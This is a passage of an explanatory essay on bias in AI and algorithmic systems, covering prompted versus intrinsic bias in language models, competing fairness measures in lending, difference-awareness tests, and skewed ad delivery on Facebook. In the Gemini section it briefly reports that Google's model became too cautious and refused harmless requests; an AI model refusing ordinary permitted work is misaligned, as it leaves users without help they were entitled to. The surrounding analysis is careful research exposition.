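In every model, the correlation between an occupation's bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94. The occupations a model linked most strongly with men before prompting were therefore nearly always the ones it linked most strongly with men afterwards. The correlation could be this high even if prompting changed the size of the bias. For example, if prompting halved the biases of three occupations from 60, 20 and −40 points to 30, 10 and −20, the correlation would be exactly 1.

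The researchers also asked one model questions about other groups, using a different measure. The correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. These figures are less informative, partly because the researchers reported only the categories with statistically significant results. The age result also compares only two groups, old and not old, over five runs, so having the same group fare worse each time is almost enough to produce a correlation near 1.

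No single change to the prompt broke the correlation in all the models. Asking a model to explain possible stereotypes or to reconsider its answer made little difference, and left the smaller Llama slightly more biased. Another method had the model reason with neutral placeholders before it saw the original words. In the smaller Llama, this cut the average bias from 27.8 points to 5.7 and the correlation from 0.98 to 0.69. In the other three models, the correlation stayed at 0.88 or more, but the bias fell by more than a third. That fall matters more than the correlation to someone concerned with outcomes, so the results are a little less bleak than the researchers' conclusion. However, the method also reduced Falcon's accuracy from 93% to 77%.

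The researchers also told models the opposite of the stereotype, for example that everyone in a mostly female job is a man. This reduced the smaller Llama's bias but nearly tripled the larger one's, from 9.9 points to 29.0, because the larger model now favoured the reversed stereotype.

Sivakumar and colleagues recommend correcting pretrained models, but they acknowledge that a correlation does not show that a model's earlier bias causes its later bias. A better test would reduce the bias inside a model and then check whether its answers to prompts improve. They lowered Mistral's intrinsic bias from 34 points to 27 by replacing the outputs of ten especially biased components with their averages, but they did not report the effect on prompted answers. The study also used the same sentences to measure intrinsic bias and bias in prompted answers, so it comes closer to asking a model the same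 question in two ways than to testing whether a stereotype carries over to a new task.

### Why the findings can both be right

Fine-tuning gives a model much more new information than prompting does. Fine-tuning changed RoBERTa's weights using more than 400,000 biographies, which contained their own stereotypes about surgeons and nurses. Even if RoBERTa's makers had removed these stereotypes beforehand, the model could have learned them again from the biographies. A prompt with three examples leaves the weights unchanged and contains little information about occupations, so the model still relies on what it learned before.

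Fine-tuning does not always replace old stereotypes, though. RoBERTa kept its bias against identity groups when the fine-tuning data did not mention them. Sivakumar and colleagues compared Mistral and Falcon before and after their developers fine-tuned them to follow instructions. The average bias fell from 40.9 points to 34.1 in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon, but the pattern across occupations barely changed. A plausible explanation is that intrinsic bias matters most when the new data contain little about the groups concerned.

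The studies also measured different correlations. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared many versions of the same embeddings to see whether the less stereotyped ones produced fairer software, while Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model. A model can keep the same ranking of occupations even if a general bias score is useless for choosing between models.

Choosing the least biased model may be hard even among models that people prompt. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared seven of them on short, artificial tests of gender and occupation bias, and on three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on an artificial test was the least biased on a realistic task no more often than chance would predict. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship,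 but a company that chose its model by the artificial tests could easily choose badly. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) concluded that a model's associations with social status do not reliably predict whether bias enters its decisions.

### Is it worth correcting a general-purpose model?

Correcting bias in a pretrained model before others adapt it is most justified when people will mostly prompt the model or use the text it generates directly. A chatbot that always makes the nurse in a story a woman may cause representational harm even if its text isn't used for another task. Early correction is less justified when a company will fine-tune the model on thousands of its own examples, because those examples can bring the stereotype back. In both situations, the finished system still needs testing, even if the pretrained model has a low score on intrinsic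 measures of bias.

Even developers who want to correct a model may not know how to change its data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an image generator that should show women in each profession in the same proportion as in official US statistics. Matching those proportions in the training data isn't enough, because models can amplify skew. The researchers argue that nobody yet knows which proportions would work. They want more research on how behaviour develops during training, and less reliance on repairs afterwards. OpenAI made one such repair after complaints that its image generator DALL-E 2 showed mostly white men when asked for a "CEO". It secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but didn't change the model. People who care most about preventing harmful outcomes might accept that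 repair if it worked reliably.

The argument is persuasive about exact targets but less so about improvement in general. The CLIP experiments showed that balancing data can move a model in the intended direction, but they did not show how far it will move. A developer can also measure the result and try again, which is routine for a small model. Repeating the pretraining of a very large model for each stereotype, however, would be extremely expensive.

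A cheaper option is to measure bias during training. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9b, a model built for research. Stopping its training early would have lowered its accuracy on a standard language test by 1.7% and reduced the gap between male and female answers, on the researchers' own measure, from 0.73 to 0.05. They tested only gender, and warn that stopping at that point could leave other biases worse.

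## How to tell whether a skewed output does harm

Stopping Pythia's training early would have nearly closed the gap between its male and female answers, but a smaller gap does not always mean less harm. Researchers measure group gaps in several ways, which often give different results, and none of them accounts for how much a decision matters to the people it affects.

### Four measures of the same decisions

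Suppose a model scores 100 people from group A and 100 from group B. Each score estimates the chance that the person is a "good case", meaning someone who will do what the model's user hopes, such as repay a loan. In group A, 75 people score 0.9 and 25 score 0.5. In group B, 25 people score 0.9 and 75 score 0.5. The scores are accurate in both groups, so 90% of the people who score 0.9 turn out to be good cases, as do 50% of those who score 0.5. The user selects everyone who scores above 0.7.

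Let S be a person's score and G the person's group. Let D be 1 if the user selects the person and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 for a good case and 0 for a bad one. P(a | b) stands for the share of the people fitting b who also fit a. Then:

selection rate = P(D = 1 | G = g)

true positive rate = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g)

false positive rate = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g)

calibration: for each score s, P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) is the same in every group g

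The true positive rate is the share of good cases that the user selects, and the false positive rate is the share of bad cases that the user selects. Group A should contain 0.9 × 75 + 0.5 × 25 = 80 good cases, and group B should contain 60. (These are averages, so some of the counts below include half a person.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 75 of 100 (75%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
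| True positive rate | 67.5 of 80 (84%) | 22.5 of 60 (37.5%) |
| False positive rate | 7.5 of 20 (37.5%) | 2.5 of 40 (6%) |
| Good cases among the people selected | 90% | 90% |
| Good cases among the people rejected | 50% | 50% |

A critic could correctly object that good cases in group A are more than twice as likely to succeed as good cases in group B, and a defender could correctly reply that a score means the same thing in both groups.

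*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes a well-known dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will be arrested again. Critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk more often than it did white defendants, and made the opposite error more often with white defendants. Other analysts replied that its estimates were equally well calibrated for both groups.

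### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The critic and the defender disagree because the groups have different base rates, or shares of good cases. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that conflict is almost unavoidable among three requirements: that scores are calibrated in each group, that good cases have the same average score in each group, and that bad cases do too. In the example, good cases average 0.84 in group A and 0.65 in group B, while bad cases average 0.65 in group A and 0.53 in group B.

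The reason takes only a little algebra. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its good cases and y the average score of its bad cases. If a score of 0.9 really means a 90% chance, and so on, the average score of the whole group must equal its base rate:

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

This rearranges to y = (1 − x) · p/(1 − p), which gives y = 4(1 − x) for group A, where p is 0.8, and y = 1.5(1 − x) for group B, where p is 0.6. The two groups can have the same x and y only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the model scores every good case 1 and every bad case 0. So all three requirements can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the requirements can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

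Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for decisions with a cut-off. If v is the share of good cases among the people selected, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate

When v is 90% in both groups, the false positive rate must be 44% of the true positive rate in group A and 17% in group B. Equalising one of these rates across the groups therefore makes the other unequal.

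These results apply to any method of prediction, including human judgement. Balancing the training data can change which of the requirements the model violates, but it cannot make the model meet all of them, because it does not change how many of the next 200 applicants will repay.

Calibration is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Suppose a lender gives all 100 people in group B a score of 0.6, ignoring everything it knows about them as individuals. The scores are still calibrated, since 60% will repay, but the lender now rejects the whole group, including the 25 people with a 90% chance of repaying. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) compares this kind of manipulation to redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to entire neighbourhoods.

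### One set of scores, two uses

Suppose a shop uses the scores to decide who gets a $5 discount coupon, and a good case is a customer who would use it. The shop misses 12.5 such customers in group A and 37.5 in group B. Each of them pays an extra $5, and the customers who get a coupon by mistake throw it away. Now suppose a bank uses the same scores for home loans. The 37.5 people it misses in group B would have repaid but cannot buy a home, and the people it approves by mistake may lose their homes and good credit.

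The skew is identical, so judging the harm has to start with what the system allocates, the consequences of each kind of error, and who bears them. If a bank loses about 2.3 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, a cut-off of 0.7 for the probability of repayment makes sense, because the expected gain and loss are then about equal (0.7 × 1 ≈ 0.3 × 2.3). That calculation omits the harm a refusal does to a family that would have repaid.

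The harm also depends on whether people have alternatives. A customer without a coupon can shop elsewhere. A loan applicant can try another bank, but that helps only if the other bank decides differently. A good case in group B has a 62.5% chance of refusal. If ten banks made their mistakes independently, fewer than one in 100 of these people would be refused by all ten, compared with 62.5% if all the banks bought the same scores.

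Losses can accumulate too. One missed coupon hardly matters, but a customer who missed one every week for ten years would lose $2,600. Someone who cannot get a loan cannot build a record of repaying one, which may lead to another refusal. Finally, the same loss matters more to a group that is already worse off. If past lenders excluded the parents of group B, the new refusals widen an existing gap in wealth. The refusals do less damage if most of group B already own homes.

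Whether a skewed output does harm can vary even within one industry. In advertising, Kleinberg and colleagues contrast showing women lower-paying jobs with failing to show professional football to a woman who likes it.

*Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, defines discrimination as a difference between groups that departs from a stated standard, such as equal accuracy, and is unacceptable given the use, the harm and the rights involved. By that definition, an auditor who looked only at the scores could not tell whether the coupon or the loan was discriminatory.

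The consequences of using an algorithm often depend on its data, so Nesta's *To Debias or Not to Debias?* goes too far in arguing that people should worry less about what goes into an algorithm than about the consequences of using it. Half of the 75 people in group B who score 0.5 would repay, but the bank cannot tell which half. If it recorded something that separated them, such as a history of paying rent on time, it could make more good loans without more defaults, which it cannot do by changing the cut-off.

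### When equal selection hurts

Without better information, the bank could still equalise the selection rates by approving 50 more people from group B, all with scores of 0.5. It should expect 25 of them to repay and 25 to default.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, developed a way to work out whether such a policy helps the group it is meant to help. They measure the change in a group's average credit score after one round of lending:

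Δμ = sum over all scores x of π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in their credit scores. The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative.

In their simulations, a borrower gains 75 points for repaying and loses 150 for defaulting. People in the example with a 90% chance of repaying therefore gain 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150 = 52.5 points on average, and people with a 50% chance lose 37.5. The table shows what happens to group B as the bank approves more people with a 50% chance.

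| Extra approvals in group B | Selection rate | Change in the group's average credit score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | +13.1 points (improvement) |
| 35 | 60% | 0 (stagnation) |
| 50 | 75% | −5.6 points (decline) |

Fairness rules do not always have this effect. With these gains and losses, a loan raises a borrower's expected credit score if the chance of repayment is above about 67%. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan will require a chance of at least 80%, so it turns away people between 67% and 80% who would have benefited on average. A rule that makes the bank lend to them improves the group's position, but a rule that also makes it lend to people with much lower chances can cancel the gain or leave the group worse off.

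Liu and colleagues prove that a bank maximising its profit never lowers a group's average score, provided that, as here, it makes money only on loans that also help the borrower on average. Requiring the bank to lend to both groups at the same rate can lower the disadvantaged group's average score if lending to that group at the other group's usual rate would do so, and if the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population. Size matters because the bank can equalise the rates by lending more to the small group or less to the large one, and making some bad loans to a small group costs less than refusing many good customers.

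The researchers also tried the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal selection lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that equal selection caused no decline. Requiring equal true positive rates caused no decline in either case. But no rule is best in every situation, and requiring equal true positive rates can reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the bank already approves a larger share of that group's applicants who would repay than of the other group's.

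The results do not show that equal selection is usually harmful. Average credit score is a narrow measure of welfare. Group B's average would fall by 5.6 points, but 25 more people would get a home loan and repay it. The model also counts no loss to people the bank refuses, and it covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues point out that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay.

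In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) used the same source of credit scores but assumed that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. They simulated how each lending policy would perform when the same people applied again. In one simulation, the policy that was most profitable at first had a cut-off of about 655 for Black applicants. For every policy with a cut-off for them between about 580 and 655, some more generous policy was later at least as good for both the lender and the group with the higher rejection rate, and better for at least one of them. The more generous policies did better because some of the additional borrowers repaid and became better customers.

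The benefit depended on how the lender pursued fairness. Lending more to Black applicants while barely changing the white cut-off could help both sides. When the lender had to close the gap between the groups, it also raised the white cut-off from about 600 to as much as 700. In that case, its later losses were lowest if it ignored fairness.

Their most worrying simulation shows why a lender's accuracy is a poor sign that borrowers are doing well. In it, defaults lowered credit scores but repayments did not raise them. As the bank lent to more Black applicants with poor prospects, many defaulted and became less likely to repay in future. The bank's decisions then became more accurate because it could correctly reject them.

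As an alternative to fairness rules, Liu and colleagues propose choosing the policy that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, that policy would lend to the 25 people in group B with a 90% chance of repaying and to nobody with a 50% chance. The selection rates would stay at 75% and 25%, so removing the skew would mean accepting a worse result by this measure.

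### When treating groups alike is the mistake

Removing a difference between groups can also make an output false or offensive. In February 2024, Google paused the Gemini chatbot feature that generated pictures of people, three weeks after launching it. Users had complained about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about an apparent refusal to show white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Elon Musk and other critics called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

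Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, admitted on Google's behalf that some of the pictures were "inaccurate or even offensive". Google had tried to make the feature show a wide range of people, but this effort "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" (quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*). The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

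A varied set of faces is reasonable when a user asks for pictures of nurses but not when they ask for pictures of Nazi soldiers. The Nazi soldier case is evidence against applying one target for variety to every request, whether engineers do it through the training data or by adjusting the outputs, but not against variety where the request leaves the person's appearance open.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in text. It defines "difference awareness" as a model's ability to treat groups differently when it should. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models it reviews, 32 count any difference between groups as a fault, so a model could score perfectly by ignoring groups altogether.

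Their own test has eight parts and 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Four parts are about facts, including American law, which allows a synagogue hiring an executive director to restrict its search to Reform Jews. The other four call for value judgments, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half.

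The researchers calculate two scores:

DiffAware = correct choices of a group ÷ all questions where the groups differ

CtxtAware = correct choices of a group ÷ (correct choices of a group + choices of a group where both should be treated alike)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 400 of the 1,000 where they do not. Both scores are 0.6. An evaluation needs both because a model that always distinguished between groups could score high on DiffAware while constantly discriminating.

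Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that difference awareness is separate from what the usual fairness tests measure. Methods for reducing bias could weaken difference awareness. A model asked to remove bias from a correct answer could change it to an incorrect one that treated the groups alike.

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) think that models often recognise differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K2.6, first decide whether group membership should matter to a question, then answer it. On the four tests about values, this method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and test. In 38, it beat asking the question directly, asking the model to reconsider its answer for bias, and giving it definitions of the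 two kinds of fairness.

This is good evidence that the way people ask matters. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because asking whether groups differ may make a model more likely to answer that they do, which would also raise DiffAware. Correcting a model's first decision also did not always improve its final answer. The questions about values have debatable answers too. One is whether anyone should make an effort to increase the share of Black Americans among college teachers, and the test counts "yes" as correct. Wang and colleagues accept that users may reject some of these values and suggest choosing only the parts of the test relevant to a given purpose.

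### Objections to aiming at outcomes

Judging harm in context is harder than measuring skew, and people who prefer to correct the data object to relying on such judgements for several reasons.

People disagree about what counts as harm. A regulator might see 25 extra defaults as irresponsible lending, while a housing campaigner might accept those defaults in exchange for 25 extra homeowners. But people also disagree about data targets, as in the choice between 500 and 900 photographs of female nurses, and about whether to equalize selection rates or error rates. Chhun and colleagues want financial institutions to make such choices explicit and to hold the whole institution responsible for them, not just its modelling team.

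Waiting for outcomes can also mean waiting until people have suffered. Developers can reduce this problem by simulating a policy or trying it on a small scale. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes training a model to meet limits on its later effects, using a measure of how people fared under an earlier model. These methods all need a good account of how decisions affect people, which selective labels make harder to get. When a harm is slow or irreversible, the objection to waiting remains strong and is a good reason to look for faults in the data before anyone uses the model.

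Companies may also lack the data to compare groups. A lender that does not record race cannot compare its refusals or balance its records by race, so this objection applies equally to preventing harm and to eliminating skew.

Chhun and colleagues recommend that auditors check combinations of traits, but even complete records may include too few people with a given combination. If only 40 applicants are young women and the bank approved half of them, the margin of error for their approval rate is about 15 percentage points either way.

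A harder objection is that the maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use. The maker can still test common uses, such as sorting job applications, and leave companies to test their own. For generative AI in finance, Chhun and colleagues recommend combining tests at three levels: the associations inside the model, its behaviour when people use it, and the resources that people receive as a result. But small companies may lack the skill or money to test their own uses. In that case, correcting obvious faults in the original model would protect more people than telling each company to look for harm.

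Representational harms are hard to measure. A bank can count the loans it refuses, but nobody can say how much harm one stereotyped picture of a nurse does, and the harm may come from millions of such pictures together. Researchers can ask members of the group what they find demeaning, or test whether the pictures change what viewers believe, but both methods are slow and give uncertain results. A target for the output, such as a minimum share of male nurses, is a reasonable substitute if someone first explains whom the present pictures harm and how. Without that explanation, engineers may apply the target where it makes no sense, as happened with Gemini's pictures of soldiers.

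### Can a skew wrong people who lose nothing?

Suppose a bank approves every qualified applicant from groups A and B on the same terms and equally quickly, but makes group B use a separate entrance. Nobody in group B loses a loan, money or time. Most people would still say the bank wrongs group B, which is a problem for anyone who thinks only people's gains and losses matter.

Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that treating people differently is wrong when it demeans them, that is, treats them as having less moral worth than others. Whether an act demeans someone depends on its social meaning, including the history and status of the person's group, and not on whether the person ends up worse off. Benjamin Eidelson similarly argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that the central wrong is failing to respect people as equals and as individuals. Kasper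 Lippert-Rasmussen instead argues in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) that discrimination is wrong when it harms people by making them worse off.

Someone who holds the harm view can reply that humiliation is itself a harm, which explains what is wrong with the separate entrance. This reply works less well for people who never find out how they were treated. The shop might give coupons to 75 people in group A and 25 in group B because its owner thinks less of group B, and by luck none of the people left out would have used one. They lose nothing and don't feel humiliated, but on Hellman's or Eidelson's account the owner may still have wronged them. The shop probably would not have wronged them if it had chosen the same people by their past purchases.

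Anyone aiming at outcomes therefore has to consider how a system treats people as well as what it leaves them with. This gives some support to the data-first instinct that the reasons behind a decision matter. But measuring the skew would not reveal the wrong, because both versions of the shop send the same 100 coupons to the same people.

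## Marketing, where much skew is harmless and some is not

The shop owner in the last example decided who would get a coupon. A company that advertises on Facebook or Google leaves most of the decision about who sees its advertisements to software, which picks one for each person whenever a space is free. The software rarely treats groups evenly. For most products this does little harm, but the same software also distributes advertisements for jobs, homes and loans.

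### How an advertisement reaches a person

An advertiser writes the text, chooses a picture, sets a budget and tells the platform who may see the advertisement. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) lists the main ways to choose this audience on Facebook: selecting people by traits such as age, location or interests, uploading a list of particular people, or asking Facebook to find others who resemble the people on a list. The advertiser also chooses an objective, such as clicks or sales.

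The platform does the rest. Whenever it has a space to fill on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the advertisements that person is eligible to see. The highest bid does not always win, because the platform also favours advertisements it expects the person to respond to. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula used by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram:

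total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Meta's software usually sets the bids too, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose a college advertises an engineering course to all adults and bids 50 cents a click. The platform expects 2% of men and 2% of women to click, so each showing is worth 1 cent in the auction, ignoring ad quality. A clothes shop offers 1.2 cents to reach a woman, while the best rival offer for a man is 0.8 cents. The college wins the auctions for men and loses those for women, although it targeted everyone and the platform predicted the same click rate for both. If the college raised its bid to 70 cents, each showing would be worth 1.4 cents and it would win both.

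The platform's predictions can have the same effect. If rivals offered 0.8 cents for everyone but the platform expected only 1% of women to click, showing the course to a woman would be worth half a cent, and the college would lose again. Skew can also arise because one group spends more time on the site, or because an advertiser asks to reach people who resemble its past customers.

### The case for leaving most of it alone

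Suppose a shop pays $1,000 to show an advertisement for maternity wear 100,000 times, and 2% of women but 0.1% of men would click on it. If only women see it, the shop gets 2,000 clicks at 50 cents each. If men and women see it equally often, the shop gets 1,050 clicks at 95 cents each, and nearly all the 50,000 showings to men waste the men's attention. A man who wants to buy maternity wear for his partner can still search for it or walk into the shop, and he will pay the same price. The same is true of razors, golf clubs and most other things people buy.

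Equal delivery would also defeat the purpose of the tool, which is to find interested people. A large company could still afford to advertise to everyone, but a small shop with an unusual product might not be able to advertise at all.

This argument holds only if people who miss the advertisement lose little and can easily find the product another way. Both are less likely to be true when the advertisement is for a job.

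### A careers campaign that reached more men

For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advertisement with the words "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and maths) in 191 countries. They targeted men and women aged 18 and over and set the same maximum bid for both, at first 20 cents a click. Men saw the advertisement about 2.53 million times, 28% more than women, who saw it about 1.98 million times.

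| Age | Showings to men | Showings to women | Extra showings to men | Men who clicked, per 1,000 showings | Women who clicked, per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
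| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Women of every age were more likely than men to click, which counts against the obvious explanation that the software had learned women were less interested. Women were also more active than men on Facebook, so they were not hard to find there.

Lambrecht and Tucker think the reason was price. The bids Facebook suggested to advertisers were on average about 5 cents higher for women than for men, and 10 to 12 cents higher for women aged 25 to 44. Records from an online retailer suggest a reason for the difference, since women were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket after clicking on an advertisement. Shops therefore had good reason to pay more to reach women, and they outbid the careers website. The website paid almost exactly the same per click for both sexes, as one would expect if it lost the more expensive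 auctions.

If this is right, correcting the data could not have removed the skew, because a clothes shop with a larger budget was enough to cause it, even without prejudiced records or a false prediction. Publishing the software's code would not have revealed much either, since it would have shown a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down.

The evidence for the price explanation is good but indirect, because Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the auctions. They call their result suggestive. The price differences also only partly match the gaps in who saw the advertisement. At ages 45 to 54, the suggested bid for women was only about 3 cents higher, yet men saw the advertisement 37% more often.

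Lambrecht and Tucker also checked whether the software had learned sexism from each country, using World Bank figures on women's work, education and legal equality. None of these figures predicted how many fewer women than men the campaign reached. However, many countries had no figures, and Lambrecht and Tucker counted those countries as scoring low, which weakens the test. When they looked at how often the ad was shown instead of how many people it reached, the gap was larger in countries where more women work and smaller in countries where more girls go to secondary school.

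Similar campaigns in the United States were also shown more often to men than to women on Google's advertising network (38,000 and 26,817 times), Twitter (66,243 and 52,363) and Instagram (9,595 and 1,560). Men were more likely to click on Instagram, so click prediction may have widened the gap there.

Lambrecht and Tucker then tried the simplest remedy, running separate campaigns for men and women. Facebook rejected the advertisement because its anti-discrimination rules barred advertisers from aiming job-related advertisements at one sex. The rule, which stopped advertisers from excluding women, also stopped them from compensating for the auction that had left women out.

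### What budgets and pictures do

Ali and colleagues separated the effect of price from the effect of prediction. When they ran identical advertisements with different budgets, the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% at high ones. This fits the price explanation, since a small budget reaches mostly the cheaper audience.

The content had a much larger effect. With the same targeting, an advertisement about bodybuilding could reach an audience over 80% male, and one about cosmetics an audience over 90% female. One about hip-hop could reach an audience more than 85% Black, and one about country music an audience more than 80% white.

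To find out whether Facebook was reacting to users' clicks or to the advertisement itself, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent. People saw only a white square, so they could not respond differently to the two kinds, but software could still detect the pictures. Facebook showed the two kinds to different audiences. It must therefore have classified the pictures automatically and guessed who would like them before anyone could click. Better data might reduce this skew, because the guess presumably comes from a model trained on past behaviour.

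Finally, the researchers advertised real jobs and homes, optimising for clicks. The table shows their most extreme results, all with identical targeting.

| Advertisement | Audience that saw it |
|---|---|
| Jobs in the timber industry | 90% male, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% female |
| Jobs with taxi companies | 75% Black |
| Homes, most heavily Black audience | over 72% Black |
| Homes, least heavily Black audience | about 51% Black |

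These figures show how skewed ad delivery can be, but they don't measure the skew of the average job advertisement. Ali and colleagues make the same point about their small sample.

A platform could defend the timber result by pointing out that more men than women have worked in the industry, and that employers may look for experience. To check this defence, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised similar jobs at two companies at the same time. The jobs needed the same qualifications, but one company employed mostly men and the other had more women.

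Suppose both companies want delivery drivers, and the first company's advertisement reaches an audience that is 60% male while the second's reaches one that is 45% male. Differences in who can drive, who was online and how much rivals were bidding would affect both advertisements equally, so they cannot explain the 15-point gap. The platform must therefore be reproducing the make-up of each company's workforce or its customers' tastes. The researchers found this kind of skew by sex on Facebook but not on LinkedIn. This suggests that a platform can make money from job advertisements without such skew, although failing to find a skew does not prove that there is none.

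None of these experiments followed people to see whether they missed out on a job or a home because they had not seen an advertisement. The harm is plausible, since people cannot apply for a job they have not heard of, but its size is unknown.

### The settlement over housing advertisements

The first remedies restricted advertisers' choices. In 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, sex and some kinds of location. The agreement did not change how Facebook delivered the ads, and ProPublica later reported that some advertisers were surprised to learn they could not reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

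In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and in advertisements for it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the government's first case against algorithmic bias under that law. The suit challenged Meta's ad-targeting options, its tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's customers, and its ad-delivery software. Meta settled the same day. It agreed to give up the similar-audience tool for housing ads, build a new delivery system, and pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed. If the government had found the new system inadequate, the Justice Department would have taken the case to trial.

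Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who see an advertisement with its eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta. People who see many advertisements count for more. The measure is

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of showings|

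If the eligible audience is half men and half women but 60% of the showings go to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%, so a tenth of the showings would have to move from women to men to match the audience. Meta calculates this separately for sex, which users report, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes.

The system repeats these measurements while an advertisement runs. Between measurements, a machine-learning model adjusts the bid for each potential viewer so that groups who have seen too little of the advertisement see more of it. The model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's race or sex.

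The target is a reference distribution like the ones for photographs of nurses, and has the same weakness. If a landlord advertises only in a region where 90% of users are white, an audience that is 90% white gets a perfect score.

### Did the system help anyone?

The system met the settlement's targets for January to April 2024. The settlement required the variance by estimated race to be no more than 10% for at least 81% of housing advertisements with over 1,000 showings. *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the independent reviewer Guidehouse, reports that 82.9% were within this limit. For sex, the requirement was 91.7% and the result was 95.5%. Guidehouse calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied.

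Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Facebook requires the label on real housing advertisements, so they used advertisements for other things, such as a hair product, golf, colleges and insurance. Each run lasted a day on a $20 budget and targeted audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records, which include race and sex.

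Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the average delivery of the adjusted advertisements, which makes those advertisements look closer to the target than they may have been. Still, the system clearly made the audiences for advertisements as different as golf and hair products more similar.

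But the adjusted advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. The advertisement for the hair product would normally have gone mostly to Black women. In four of six tests with it, the system made the audience more even by reaching fewer people in both of the groups compared.

When an adjustment to reduce skew means that fewer people in both groups see an advertisement, the harm depends on what is being advertised. Suppose 800 white and 200 Black people would have seen an advertisement for a flat, and after the adjustment 450 white and 180 Black people see it. Fewer Black people know about the flat, but they are now 29% of the viewers instead of 20%. Since only one household can have the flat, the chance that a Black household gets it has probably improved. If the advertisement were for a free careers website, which any number of people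 can use, both groups would be worse off.

The settlement's wording also leaves gaps. It counts showings rather than people, so Meta could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and record no variance by sex. It also gives large and small campaigns equal weight. Imana and colleagues found, using data on political advertisements, that 79% of all showings would go unadjusted if Meta left out the largest 19% of campaigns, as the target for race would allow. They do not claim that Meta does this.

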